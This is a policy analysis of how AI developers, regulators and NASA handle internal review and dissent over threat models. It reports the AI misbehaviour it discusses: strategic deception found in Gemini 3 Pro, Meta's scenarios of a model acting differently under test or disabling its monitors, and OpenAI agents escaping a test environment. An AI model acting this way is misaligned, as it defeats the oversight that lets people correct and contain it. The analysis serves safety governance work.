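Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk.

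The conclusion is plausible, particularly because most of the conversations were short. But the check was weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker could hide most easily because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Reading the other 348 would not have taken long.

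A second incident on the same platforms showed that contractors were a realistic threat. In April 2026, after a tip from an outsider, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

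### Two kinds of error

The missing filters involved both a factual error and an error in the threat model. The filters weren't running on this traffic, and Anthropic now says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". That assessment didn't treat contractors as possible attackers, so nobody had a reason to check whether the filters covered them. The factual error might have lasted days instead of eleven months if the threat model had been complete.

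Several of the other problems divide in the same way.

| Subject | Error of fact | Gap in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a no | It overlooked dangerous acceleration before full automation |
| Contractor platforms | The biological filters were off | It had not considered the platforms as a way in |
| Hacking during evaluations | The tests had access to the real internet | No listed pathway covered a model that mistakes real systems for a simulation |

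An auditor can find errors of the first kind by testing a filter, reading the survey responses or trying to reach the internet from inside the test. These checks would not reveal a missing pathway, but a reviewer could look for one by listing everyone and everything with access to a model and asking what each could do with it. A reviewer making such a list would have been unlikely to overlook the 50,000 contractors.

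Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low rather than very low. It was right to revise the rating even though it found no misuse, because the rating describes how much could have gone wrong, and the company had been less protected than it thought. Discovering this gap also made Anthropic think it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". Such issues are also more likely in the safeguards for the other threat models, since the same company built them and the same process approved them.

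### Where the disagreement appears

Very little of the staff criticism that Anthropic collects on its Risk Reports is public. The clearest sign of disagreement over the February assessment is that five employees initially gave worrying answers to the survey. Anthropic reported a unanimous result after contacting them.

In the August report, Anthropic also acknowledges that its staff disagree about how likely a catastrophe from automated research is. Claude's review revealed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. The more cautious side won, which is encouraging, but readers don't learn what the arguments were or how many people held each view.

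Neither report appears to include a dissent by a named employee or team. In 2025, Anthropic had published the Alignment Stress-Testing Team's critique of a report that no decision depended on. It could have done something similar in August by printing a page from each side of the argument over the rating, with names removed to avoid embarrassing anyone.

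## Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI: what their documents say about reviewers

Google DeepMind and Meta both updated their safety frameworks in April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes how Meta develops its threat models and names the two executives who decide on releases. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the dangers clearly but doesn't identify who approves anything. Neither company promises to record a reviewer's dissent. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have each made specific executives or staff responsible for severe risks, mostly at a late stage.

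| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | "The appropriate governance function" | Research or product teams, and other reviewers "as needed" |
| At what stage? | Before external releases and some internal uses | At expert workshops before testing, and again before release |
| How independent are they? | Not specified | Outside experts attend "where relevant"; the approvers also run the process |
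| What power do they have? | A release needs the unnamed function's agreement | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve or ask for more work |
| What do they write down, and for whom? | An assessment of the remaining risk, for the unnamed function | A public report, which should cover the internal process behind the release |

### Google DeepMind's unnamed approvers

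Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It does this for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of automated AI research and misaligned models. In April it added a lower tier for harm that would be significant but not severe.

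The framework doesn't require anyone to approve the routes themselves. Staff draw on internal lists of risks, the company's own experts and outside research. At least once a year, the company checks whether the framework is still suitable and whether staff have followed it, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. This is the closest thing to a review of the threat models, and it could happen months after the tests that depend on them.

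Each of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels has an alert threshold slightly below it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and draw up a response plan. Google DeepMind (2025) named councils that could approve such a plan, including its AGI Safety Council. The 2026 version names no council and doesn't specify who approves the plan.

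Google DeepMind allows the response to an alert to include moving the alert threshold, if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. That is sensible when an alert comes much too early. But whoever moves the threshold is deciding how much warning the company will get next time, so somebody who doesn't work on the model ought to check their reasoning.

Google DeepMind's rule for releases is firmer. An external release can happen "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The same applies to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, when a model has reached the relevant threshold for research or misalignment. Google DeepMind can skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers, but only if the governance function accepts the risk. A rule like this would at least have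 required someone to make a decision about Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India.

Whether the power is a veto depends on who holds it, since the "function" could be an independent committee or the executive who wants to launch the model. The holder is probably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases", according to Google's responsibility report (Google, 2026). The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council could show directors the dangers early, but the forum reviews launches and so meets too late to correct the choice of what to test.

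An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called its new governance section "thin". The section is one paragraph, in which Google DeepMind promises clearly defined responsibilities and "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" but doesn't describe any of them.

Google DeepMind's framework assumes that a release adds little risk if other companies' models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. This assumption would particularly benefit from a named reviewer. Google DeepMind treats it as one of several ordinary factors in the assessment, and using it doesn't bring in anyone more senior. At Anthropic, relying heavily on the same argument brings in the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

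The other assumption is that background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop employees from misusing a model's dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind says its current assessment supports this, and it has added measures against theft of a model by insiders. Its controls may be much better than the vetting of Anthropic's contractors, but someone should check whether they are.

### What the Gemini 3 Pro report reveals

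Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains well where its threat models come from. For cyberattacks, staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two subject experts per attack then estimated what each phase had cost, and staff estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

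Suppose an attack cost $100,000, and an expert thinks $60,000 of that went on a phase that AI could fully automate. Automating it would cut the cost to $40,000. If that phase actually cost only $20,000, the attack would still cost $80,000. Google DeepMind used estimates like these to interpret its test results, so an expert's mistake could make the same score look alarming or harmless. Only one or two experts worked on each attack, so another specialist would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

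The other threat models rest on less data. For CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind staff used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgment, and the company calls the resulting harm estimates highly uncertain. For manipulation, staff focused on high-risk areas where internal experts thought severe harm was "least remote". They didn't try to quantify the dangers of automated research because there was no history to learn from. These are reasonable starting points, but most rely on the company's own experts to decide what matters, and those experts may share blind spots.

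The report also shows how redefining a threshold can affect whether a model reaches it. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. In September 2025, the company revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro came out two months later and didn't reach the revised alert threshold, even though it beat Deep Think on one set of biology tests and did about as well on virology troubleshooting.

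Google DeepMind kept its safeguards on as a precaution, so the change may have made no practical difference to users. The change may also have been right, because exam-style biology questions are a poor test of whether anyone could build a weapon. But its timing gives the same reason for suspicion as Anthropic's edit to its security rules just before it released Claude Opus 4.

Outside testers also examined Gemini 3 Pro, using their own methods. In chemistry and biology, they found that the model could save time for technically trained users but was of minimal use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. This is some of the most direct evidence for worrying about trained biologists. Google DeepMind's threshold covers people with low to medium resources, whatever their skill, so it can include them. The company judged that saving time wasn't enough to cause additional severe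 harm. That might not hold if the model saved a year rather than an afternoon, so a reviewer would want to know how much time the testers meant.

Other external testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Internal experts replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was bad at hiding what it was doing. It had solved only one of four tests of stealth and three of 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation. Readers can see both the testers' concern and the company's answer, which they can't for any objection by an employee.

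Google DeepMind sensibly has separate thresholds for a model that speeds up AI research and one that automates it, but it used the same benchmark for both. It reasoned that a model below the warning level for automation couldn't yet be speeding up research substantially. This assumes that a model has to do well on a handful of research tasks before it can make researchers much faster, a weakness METR later found in Anthropic's argument too. Google DeepMind's argument is still safer than Anthropic's, because the warning comes well before full automation. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the company assessed acceleration and automation separately. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" but said that some parts of AI research were becoming automated.

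The Gemini 3 Pro report ends by saying that the launch was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes". It doesn't identify who approved the launch, or mention a council, a vote or a disagreement. The same report does name the committee that approved one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could change the beliefs and behaviour of 610 volunteers. That committee sits inside Google DeepMind, but academics from outside the company chair and staff it. Google DeepMind is therefore willing to put outsiders on an internal review body and say so publicly.

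### How Meta's workshops build a threat model

Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent, because it expects these to change more slowly than AI capabilities. It then works backwards:

1. Choose a catastrophic outcome, such as people with little skill obtaining a known chemical or biological weapon.
2. Describe "threat scenarios" that could lead to it. In one, a small group learns enough science to complete complex laboratory work.
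3. List the abilities a model would need in order to help, such as explaining technical information to people who aren't experts.
4. Design tests for those abilities, and for whether the model would substantially contribute to the whole scenario.

Meta does much of the early work at workshops, where it invites its own specialists and, where relevant, outside experts to identify outcomes and scenarios that aren't yet on its lists. Some subjects also require government officials, who know things about weapons that a company doesn't. If the participants find something new, Meta designs a test for it, with outside advice where relevant. Ideas can also come from published research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses.

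Meta runs threat modeling exercises periodically and when a model seems likely to contribute substantially to a threat scenario. It may also run one in advance when a model has new capabilities. Meta usually runs another before release, when staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, which gives it a second chance to notice a missing pathway. At OpenAI, staff usually reconsider the pathways only after a model has crossed a threshold.

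Meta's framework covers only dangers that meet four criteria, which closely match OpenAI's five. The main differences are that Meta sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and that it requires at least one scenario it can simulate rather than a measurable danger. The framework can therefore also exclude dangers that are gradual or hard to test. Meta says it handles some of these through other safety processes, and it keeps a separate list of possible catastrophes that need more research.

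Meta uses the workshops mainly to write threat models rather than review them. An expert who has spent a day constructing a scenario will have trouble noticing what is wrong with it. Meta also doesn't specify who chooses the experts, whether they see the finished version, or what happens if they think something is missing. It could make the workshops much more useful by showing the final list to a few specialists who hadn't attended and asking what they would add. This would take little effort, and the answers would be a fair test of how complete the list was.

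### The biologist and the unlisted pathway

In biology and chemistry, the process has produced a broader set of attackers than OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds cover.

| Attacker | What Meta wants to prevent | Example scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate skill | The spread of known medium-impact weapons | A small group learns to complete complex laboratory work |
| High skill | The spread of high-impact weapons comparable to known ones | A well-resourced group obtains an agent and scales up production |
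| High skill, extensive resources | A new high-impact biological weapon | A group develops one meaningfully faster |

The second row covers skilled people who want help with a known agent, a case that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds leave out. Under the third, faster development counts as a danger, whereas Anthropic's 2026 threshold depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. The rows might still not cover a trained biologist working alone, because the second involves a well-resourced group.

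The abilities Meta lists for these skilled groups are less convincing. The main one is "PhD level knowledge" of the relevant specialities, which such a group may already have. That knowledge would help a team that lacked one speciality, but a complete team would gain more from speed or help with mistakes. A test of knowledge could therefore miss the danger the scenario describes. A microbiologist could find this sort of gap in a few minutes by reading one row of Meta's table.

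For loss of control, Meta watches a few key controls instead of trying to list every way an AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself. Its threat modelling suggested that many of those pathways require the same few controls to fail first. The two it currently concentrates on are its ability to understand a model before deploying it and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. The scenarios include a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and one that disables its monitors.

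This is a promising answer to Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's eight pathways, that safeguards built around a list may fail against anything outside it. Monitoring the controls can catch a pathway nobody has imagined, as long as that pathway has to defeat one of them. But the list of controls can also be incomplete. Meta defines loss of control as being unable to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" an AI system, yet containment isn't one of its two priorities. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment three months after Meta published this version.

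The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry's association, recommends updating cyber threat models regularly as attackers find new methods. Meta and Google DeepMind both promise to review their frameworks at least once a year. A year is a long time at the present pace, so Meta's practice of using incidents and near misses to develop new scenarios is probably more valuable than the annual deadline.

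### What changed at Meta in 2026

Meta released the new version, which replaced its Frontier AI Framework, on 8 April, along with a safety report on its model Muse Spark. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the update "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new version adds loss of control as a category and changes the wording on threat modelling in two useful ways.

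Under the 2025 rules, Meta had to hold an exercise if it found that a model could "enable the end-to-end execution" of a threat scenario. Now it must hold one if a model is likely to contribute substantially to a scenario. This threshold is much lower, and a model that can do only nine of the ten steps in an attack would meet it.

The old version also called for an exercise in advance if Meta expected a model to go significantly beyond the current frontier. The new version refers instead to models with new capabilities. The change matters because Meta isn't always in the lead, and a model can be dangerous in a new way without going beyond the frontier.

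Meta has also closed some of the gaps that let releases avoid review. It must do a preliminary assessment before it tests a more capable model on a small percentage of users. But it presumes that a "non-material" modification leaves the risk level unchanged, even if the modification makes the model more capable in a dangerous area. Meta doesn't specify who decides whether a modification is material. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the presumption can be wrong.

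### Who decides at Meta

The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for risk assessments, public reports and updates to the framework. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work. Together they decide whether a model's risk before safeguards is moderate, high or critical.

It is less clear who has the final say on a release. One passage says the Chief AI Officer "or" the director can approve a model, while another says deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The passages are compatible if the two officials always agree. But if the director wants to stop a release and the Chief AI Officer doesn't, neither passage prevents the Chief AI Officer from going ahead alone. The director therefore seems to only be able to recommend, despite the stronger wording.

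At Meta, neither the Chief AI Officer nor the first reviewers of the remaining-risk assessment are independent of the work. The officer oversees the whole evaluation process, and the first reviewers are the relevant research or product teams, who may have built the model. Meta keeps some safety tests secret from the staff who train its models, so that they can't tune a model to pass. A separate internal governance team periodically reviews the company's risk management, and the board oversees compliance.

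Meta has made some decisions in advance, which leaves less room for pressure before a launch. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A score of 75% in any category leads to harder tests. This threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, since a model that succeeds on 13% of individual attempts has about a 75% chance of at least one success in ten. Until the harder tests are finished, Meta treats the model as high risk and won't deploy it as planned, so a manager in a hurry has a reason to get them done.

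An example Meta gives for biological safeguards is much less reassuring. A model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. At a 40% rate, if each attempt were independent, a user would get an unsafe answer within three attempts about 94% of the time. Meta says it may require more for more dangerous models, and other protections could catch a persistent user. I would still expect any competent red cell to examine the 40% threshold first.

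In April, Meta was still developing a procedure for employees to report concerns confidentially or anonymously. It would cover breaches of the framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second category is valuable because it could include a mistaken threat model. But every report would go to the Chief AI Officer and the director as well as the governance team, so an employee who thinks those two have approved a bad threat model would have to complain to them. Anthropic avoids this by letting employees choose who receives a report.

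Meta also promises that its safety reports will describe the internal process behind each recommendation to release a model. If it does this fully, outsiders will learn more than they can from Google DeepMind's single sentence. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares several reports, including those on Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro, warns that readers may otherwise get "a summary of institutional judgement" that they can only partly trace back to the decision.

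### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

These three companies have published less about the stage before testing. The arrangements below are the ones they set out in their 2025 frameworks.

Microsoft wrote its own framework after the period when it had a joint safety board with OpenAI. Staff send their test results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision. The officers must also be satisfied that the assessment was a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. How well this check works depends on the delegates, who might be senior and independent or might work closely with the people asking for approval.

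At Amazon, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities must report any model that exceeds a threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president responsible for the team that developed the model. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Including the chief security officer is a good idea because the senior vice president has an interest in the launch. But if the threat model names the wrong attacker and the test finds nothing, the rule doesn't require anyone to report to the chief security officer.

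xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", with one person responsible for each major danger, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A named owner makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. The owner's job is to reduce the risk, though, and a person who is also the judge of whether they have succeeded isn't much of a check. The missing model card for Grok 4 is also a reason not to treat xAI's plans as proof of what it does.

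Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Chinese developers may well review their threat models internally, but the study includes no published process of theirs to compare with Meta's.

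## What European and American law requires of internal review

The law now requires parts of internal review. In the European Union, developers that sign a code of practice commit to writing threat models, separating the people who take risks from those who monitor them, and reporting the results to a regulator. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own governance rules, and it protects employees who assess severe risks. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not include that protection. None of the three requires a developer to record a reviewer's dissent or give any reviewer a veto.

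### The legal force of the European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models make possible. Following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way to show that they have done so. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive evidence.

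Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers threat models. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These models include GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

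### What the code requires of a threat model

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, use the term "risk modelling" for what AI companies usually call threat modelling. A company that signs the chapter commits to four steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others.
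2. **Write scenarios.** Measure 2.2 calls for "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, including an appropriate number and level of detail.
3. **Model the risk.** Under Measure 3.3, the company builds on those scenarios with methods that are at least state of the art. It also uses evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents, published research or interviews with experts.
4. **Estimate the probability and severity of harm.** Words such as "moderate" are acceptable, so the code doesn't solve the problem of reviewers who agree on a word but disagree about the number.

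The European code's compulsory list limits a company's freedom to drop a whole category, as OpenAI did with persuasion three months before the code came out. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so the European code is the more likely reason OpenAI's 2026 compliance document covers the subject again.

The code does less to ensure that companies consider different pathways within a risk category. It describes CBRN risk as including accidents as well as attacks, and greater harm as well as easier access, so a company that considered only novices would struggle to argue that it had covered the whole risk. But the company judges how many scenarios are appropriate, and it could decide that it doesn't need one involving a trained biologist.

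That choice also affects the tests, because evaluators must be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of a model as the attackers in the scenarios. If every scenario involves a novice, this rule doesn't require evaluators to try anything that only a skilled attacker would think of. The chapter does require some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which might reveal a danger that no scenario covers.

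### Separating the people who take risks from those who check them

Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four responsibilities. Companies can choose their own arrangement, but those that use the following one are presumed under the code to have done this properly. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
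| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance to the board that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The third row is the most useful for threat models because it gives responsibility for the assessment to someone who isn't in charge of the launch. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers, who also held senior technical posts, would not have fitted that description. The fourth row would be new to many developers, given how poorly their frameworks scored on internal audit in the study by Stelling and colleagues.

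None of the four people or bodies has to approve a threat model. A framework or report counts as "confirmed" only after it receives the approvals that the company's own procedures require. If those procedures don't require approval of a threat model, the code doesn't require it either.

Measure 8.3 is about a "healthy risk culture". Companies commit to promoting one and to making sure that the people responsible for risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Samwald and colleagues list several signs of such a culture:

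- Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- The people who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns.
- The company acts appropriately on internal reports.
- It doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe is true.

These would help an internal critic a great deal, but they are only examples, so a company could lack one, such as the surveys, and still argue that its culture was healthy.

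### What the AI Office sees

A company must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report covers how the company identified the risks, the results of its risk modelling, and its assumptions about how people will use the model. The company must also justify accepting the risks, give foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

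The AI Office therefore gets much more of a threat model than the public, which receives a summary at most. But the report is due only by the time the AI model goes on the market, and the office doesn't have to approve it first. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. The interim version has to include the justification but not the risk modelling behind it, so the office might not see the threat model until three weeks after the AI model's release.

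Companies must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show the AI Office this information on request. They don't have to collect it in one place until the office asks. An official could ask why a company rejected a pathway, but would first need to suspect that somebody had proposed it.

### California: a company's own rules become enforceable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure they follow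 their own processes.

The law lets a company choose its own practices. But the company must then follow what it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary promise about internal review can therefore become a legal duty. If a company's framework requires a committee to approve every threat model and staff use one the committee never saw, the attorney general may have a case.

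This gives companies an incentive to write vague rules, because precise ones are easier to break. Google DeepMind could hardly violate its promise that "the appropriate governance function" will accept a model's remaining risk, since outsiders don't know who that is. A company can also change an inconvenient rule, as long as it publishes any material change and its justification within 30 days.

The penalties are small for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The California bill originally allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

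SB 53 also covers models that only employees use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. For a system like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release, the summaries could regularly give the state information it wouldn't get from a launch.

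### Who gets protection in California

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most people who write or review threat models. Amendments to the bill removed contractors from this protection, so it wouldn't extend to the outside specialists whom Meta invites to its workshops.

A developer may not prevent or punish reports of danger or lawbreaking that covered employees make to the attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over them, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

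The protection is fairly strong in court, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for the same two kinds of report. A person needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. It may withhold a report from an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, but SB 53 doesn't require this. That matters at Meta, which planned in April to send every such report to the two executives who approve its releases.

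Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance already includes quarterly reports to the board. California requires every large developer to have a similar channel and to send monthly replies to the person who complained, which makes complaints harder to ignore.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on internal governance are nearly identical to California's, except that a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Large developers must send summaries of internal-use assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule they propose. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

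New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November and that the new office has opened registration for large developers. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets of an executive order by President Trump directing agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

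The RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers or require an anonymous reporting channel. It leaves employees' rights under other laws intact, so New York's general employment law may still protect them.

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that includes confidential reporting channels, whistleblower protections and annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The whistleblower rules begin in January 2027 and the audits a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

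### An expert who loses the argument

Suppose a microbiologist at a large developer thinks its threat model should include trained biologists who want help with a known agent. The manager in charge disagrees, and the company, following its own procedure, prepares to test only novices.

| Rules | What the company must write | Who sees it | Is the microbiologist protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | A Model Report with its assumptions, risk modelling and reasons for proceeding | The AI Office, around the time of release | Possibly, under separate whistleblower law |
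| California | A summary of its risk assessment at release, and updates if the microbiologist uses the anonymous channel | The public sees the summary; officers and directors see the report and response | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger |
| New York, from 2027 | A summary of its risk assessment at release | The public | Not under the RAISE Act |

None of these rules requires the company to write down its microbiologist's objection before testing begins. The European Model Report might later reveal the assumption that only novices need help, and an alert official could question it. But the official wouldn't necessarily learn that the microbiologist had questioned it months earlier.

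In California, telling the manager can count as a protected report, but it is hard to show a specific and substantial danger from a model that nobody has tested. The best evidence would be a trial with biologists, which the company has decided not to run. The microbiologist could instead cite published research showing that similar models help experts, but a court might find that too general.

The microbiologist also can't easily claim that the company broke the law, because the company followed its own framework. In Europe, the microbiologist would have to argue that the scenarios weren't "appropriate". The code leaves the EU's whistleblower directive in force, and the AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. But it is hard to tell whether a disputed threat model amounts to a breach, and an employee who reports one would be risking their career on the answer.

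California's anonymous channel is the best option, because the microbiologist needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. It lets the microbiologist put a lost argument into a written report that directors should see within about three months. That may still be too late, because a company could test and release a model before the next quarterly update. OpenAI reportedly finished its formal risk tests of GPT-4o in about a week. Anonymity may not protect the microbiologist much either, if nobody else has been arguing for the missing pathway.

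### What the three sets of rules leave out

The European code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all leave the following to the company:

- whether to keep a minority opinion when reviewers disagree;
- whether the authors of a threat model must answer an objection;
- whether to tell the board that somebody overruled a reviewer;
- whether any reviewer can stop a test or a release.

The European commitment to proceed only if the risks are acceptable comes closest to a veto, but the company itself decides whether they are. Legislators may have had good reasons for not requiring more. Small and large developers need different committees, and if companies had to keep a record of dissent, cautious lawyers might try to keep disagreements out of writing.

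The code requires a company to explain whether and how input from independent external evaluators informed its decision, and to include their available reports in what it sends to the AI Office. It requires neither for the company's own red cell. An outside evaluator's objection is therefore much more likely to reach the regulator than the same objection from an employee, even though the employee may have seen the problem earlier and known more about it.

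*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. New York could act sooner because its new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Without another law, the office could ask large developers to list in each quarterly summary the objections they overruled, at least for models they use internally.

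## How other high-risk fields record dissent, and proposals to do the same in AI

NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have written procedures that let an employee who loses a technical argument take it to someone more senior, who has to give reasons for the decision. Bank regulators expect the experts who check a financial model to have enough influence to get it changed. An AI developer could adopt similar rules for its threat models, and several researchers have proposed ways to do so. But many NRC employees have been unwilling to use their procedure, and NASA's didn't prevent an ugly dispute over astronauts' safety in 2024.

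### NASA: taking an objection up the hierarchy

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts, investigators recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the arrangement NASA settled on, in which engineers and safety specialists work alongside a project but have their own funding and chain of command. Some of them hold "technical authority", which includes ruling on requests to depart from technical requirements. The project manager remains responsible for the result.

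NASA's governance handbook (2020) normally requires whoever set a requirement to approve any exception to it, and the next level of management hears about the exception and can overrule it. Anthropic's 2025 decision to exempt more kinds of insider from its security rules had much the same effect as an exception. A rule like NASA's would have required someone senior to examine the decision as an exception.

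An employee who disagrees with a decision at NASA can support it anyway or raise a Formal Dissent, which has four steps:

1. The employee asks NASA to record the dissent and resolve it.
2. The two sides establish which facts they agree on, and each sets out its position, reasons and recommendation.
3. They present the dispute together to the next level of management, which decides.
4. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal, level by level, as far as the head of NASA.

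At NASA, a manager who rejects a dissent on appeal must explain why to the employee and to higher-level managers. Staff with technical authority guide the dissenter through the process and make sure somebody documents the outcome. According to the agency's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, NASA wanted a uniform process because some dissenting views had never reached the right decision-makers.

The second step would be especially useful to an AI developer. The microbiologist who wants to include trained biologists in a threat model might find that the manager agrees the AI model helps those biologists and disagrees only about whether that help is dangerous. The two could then look for evidence on that point.

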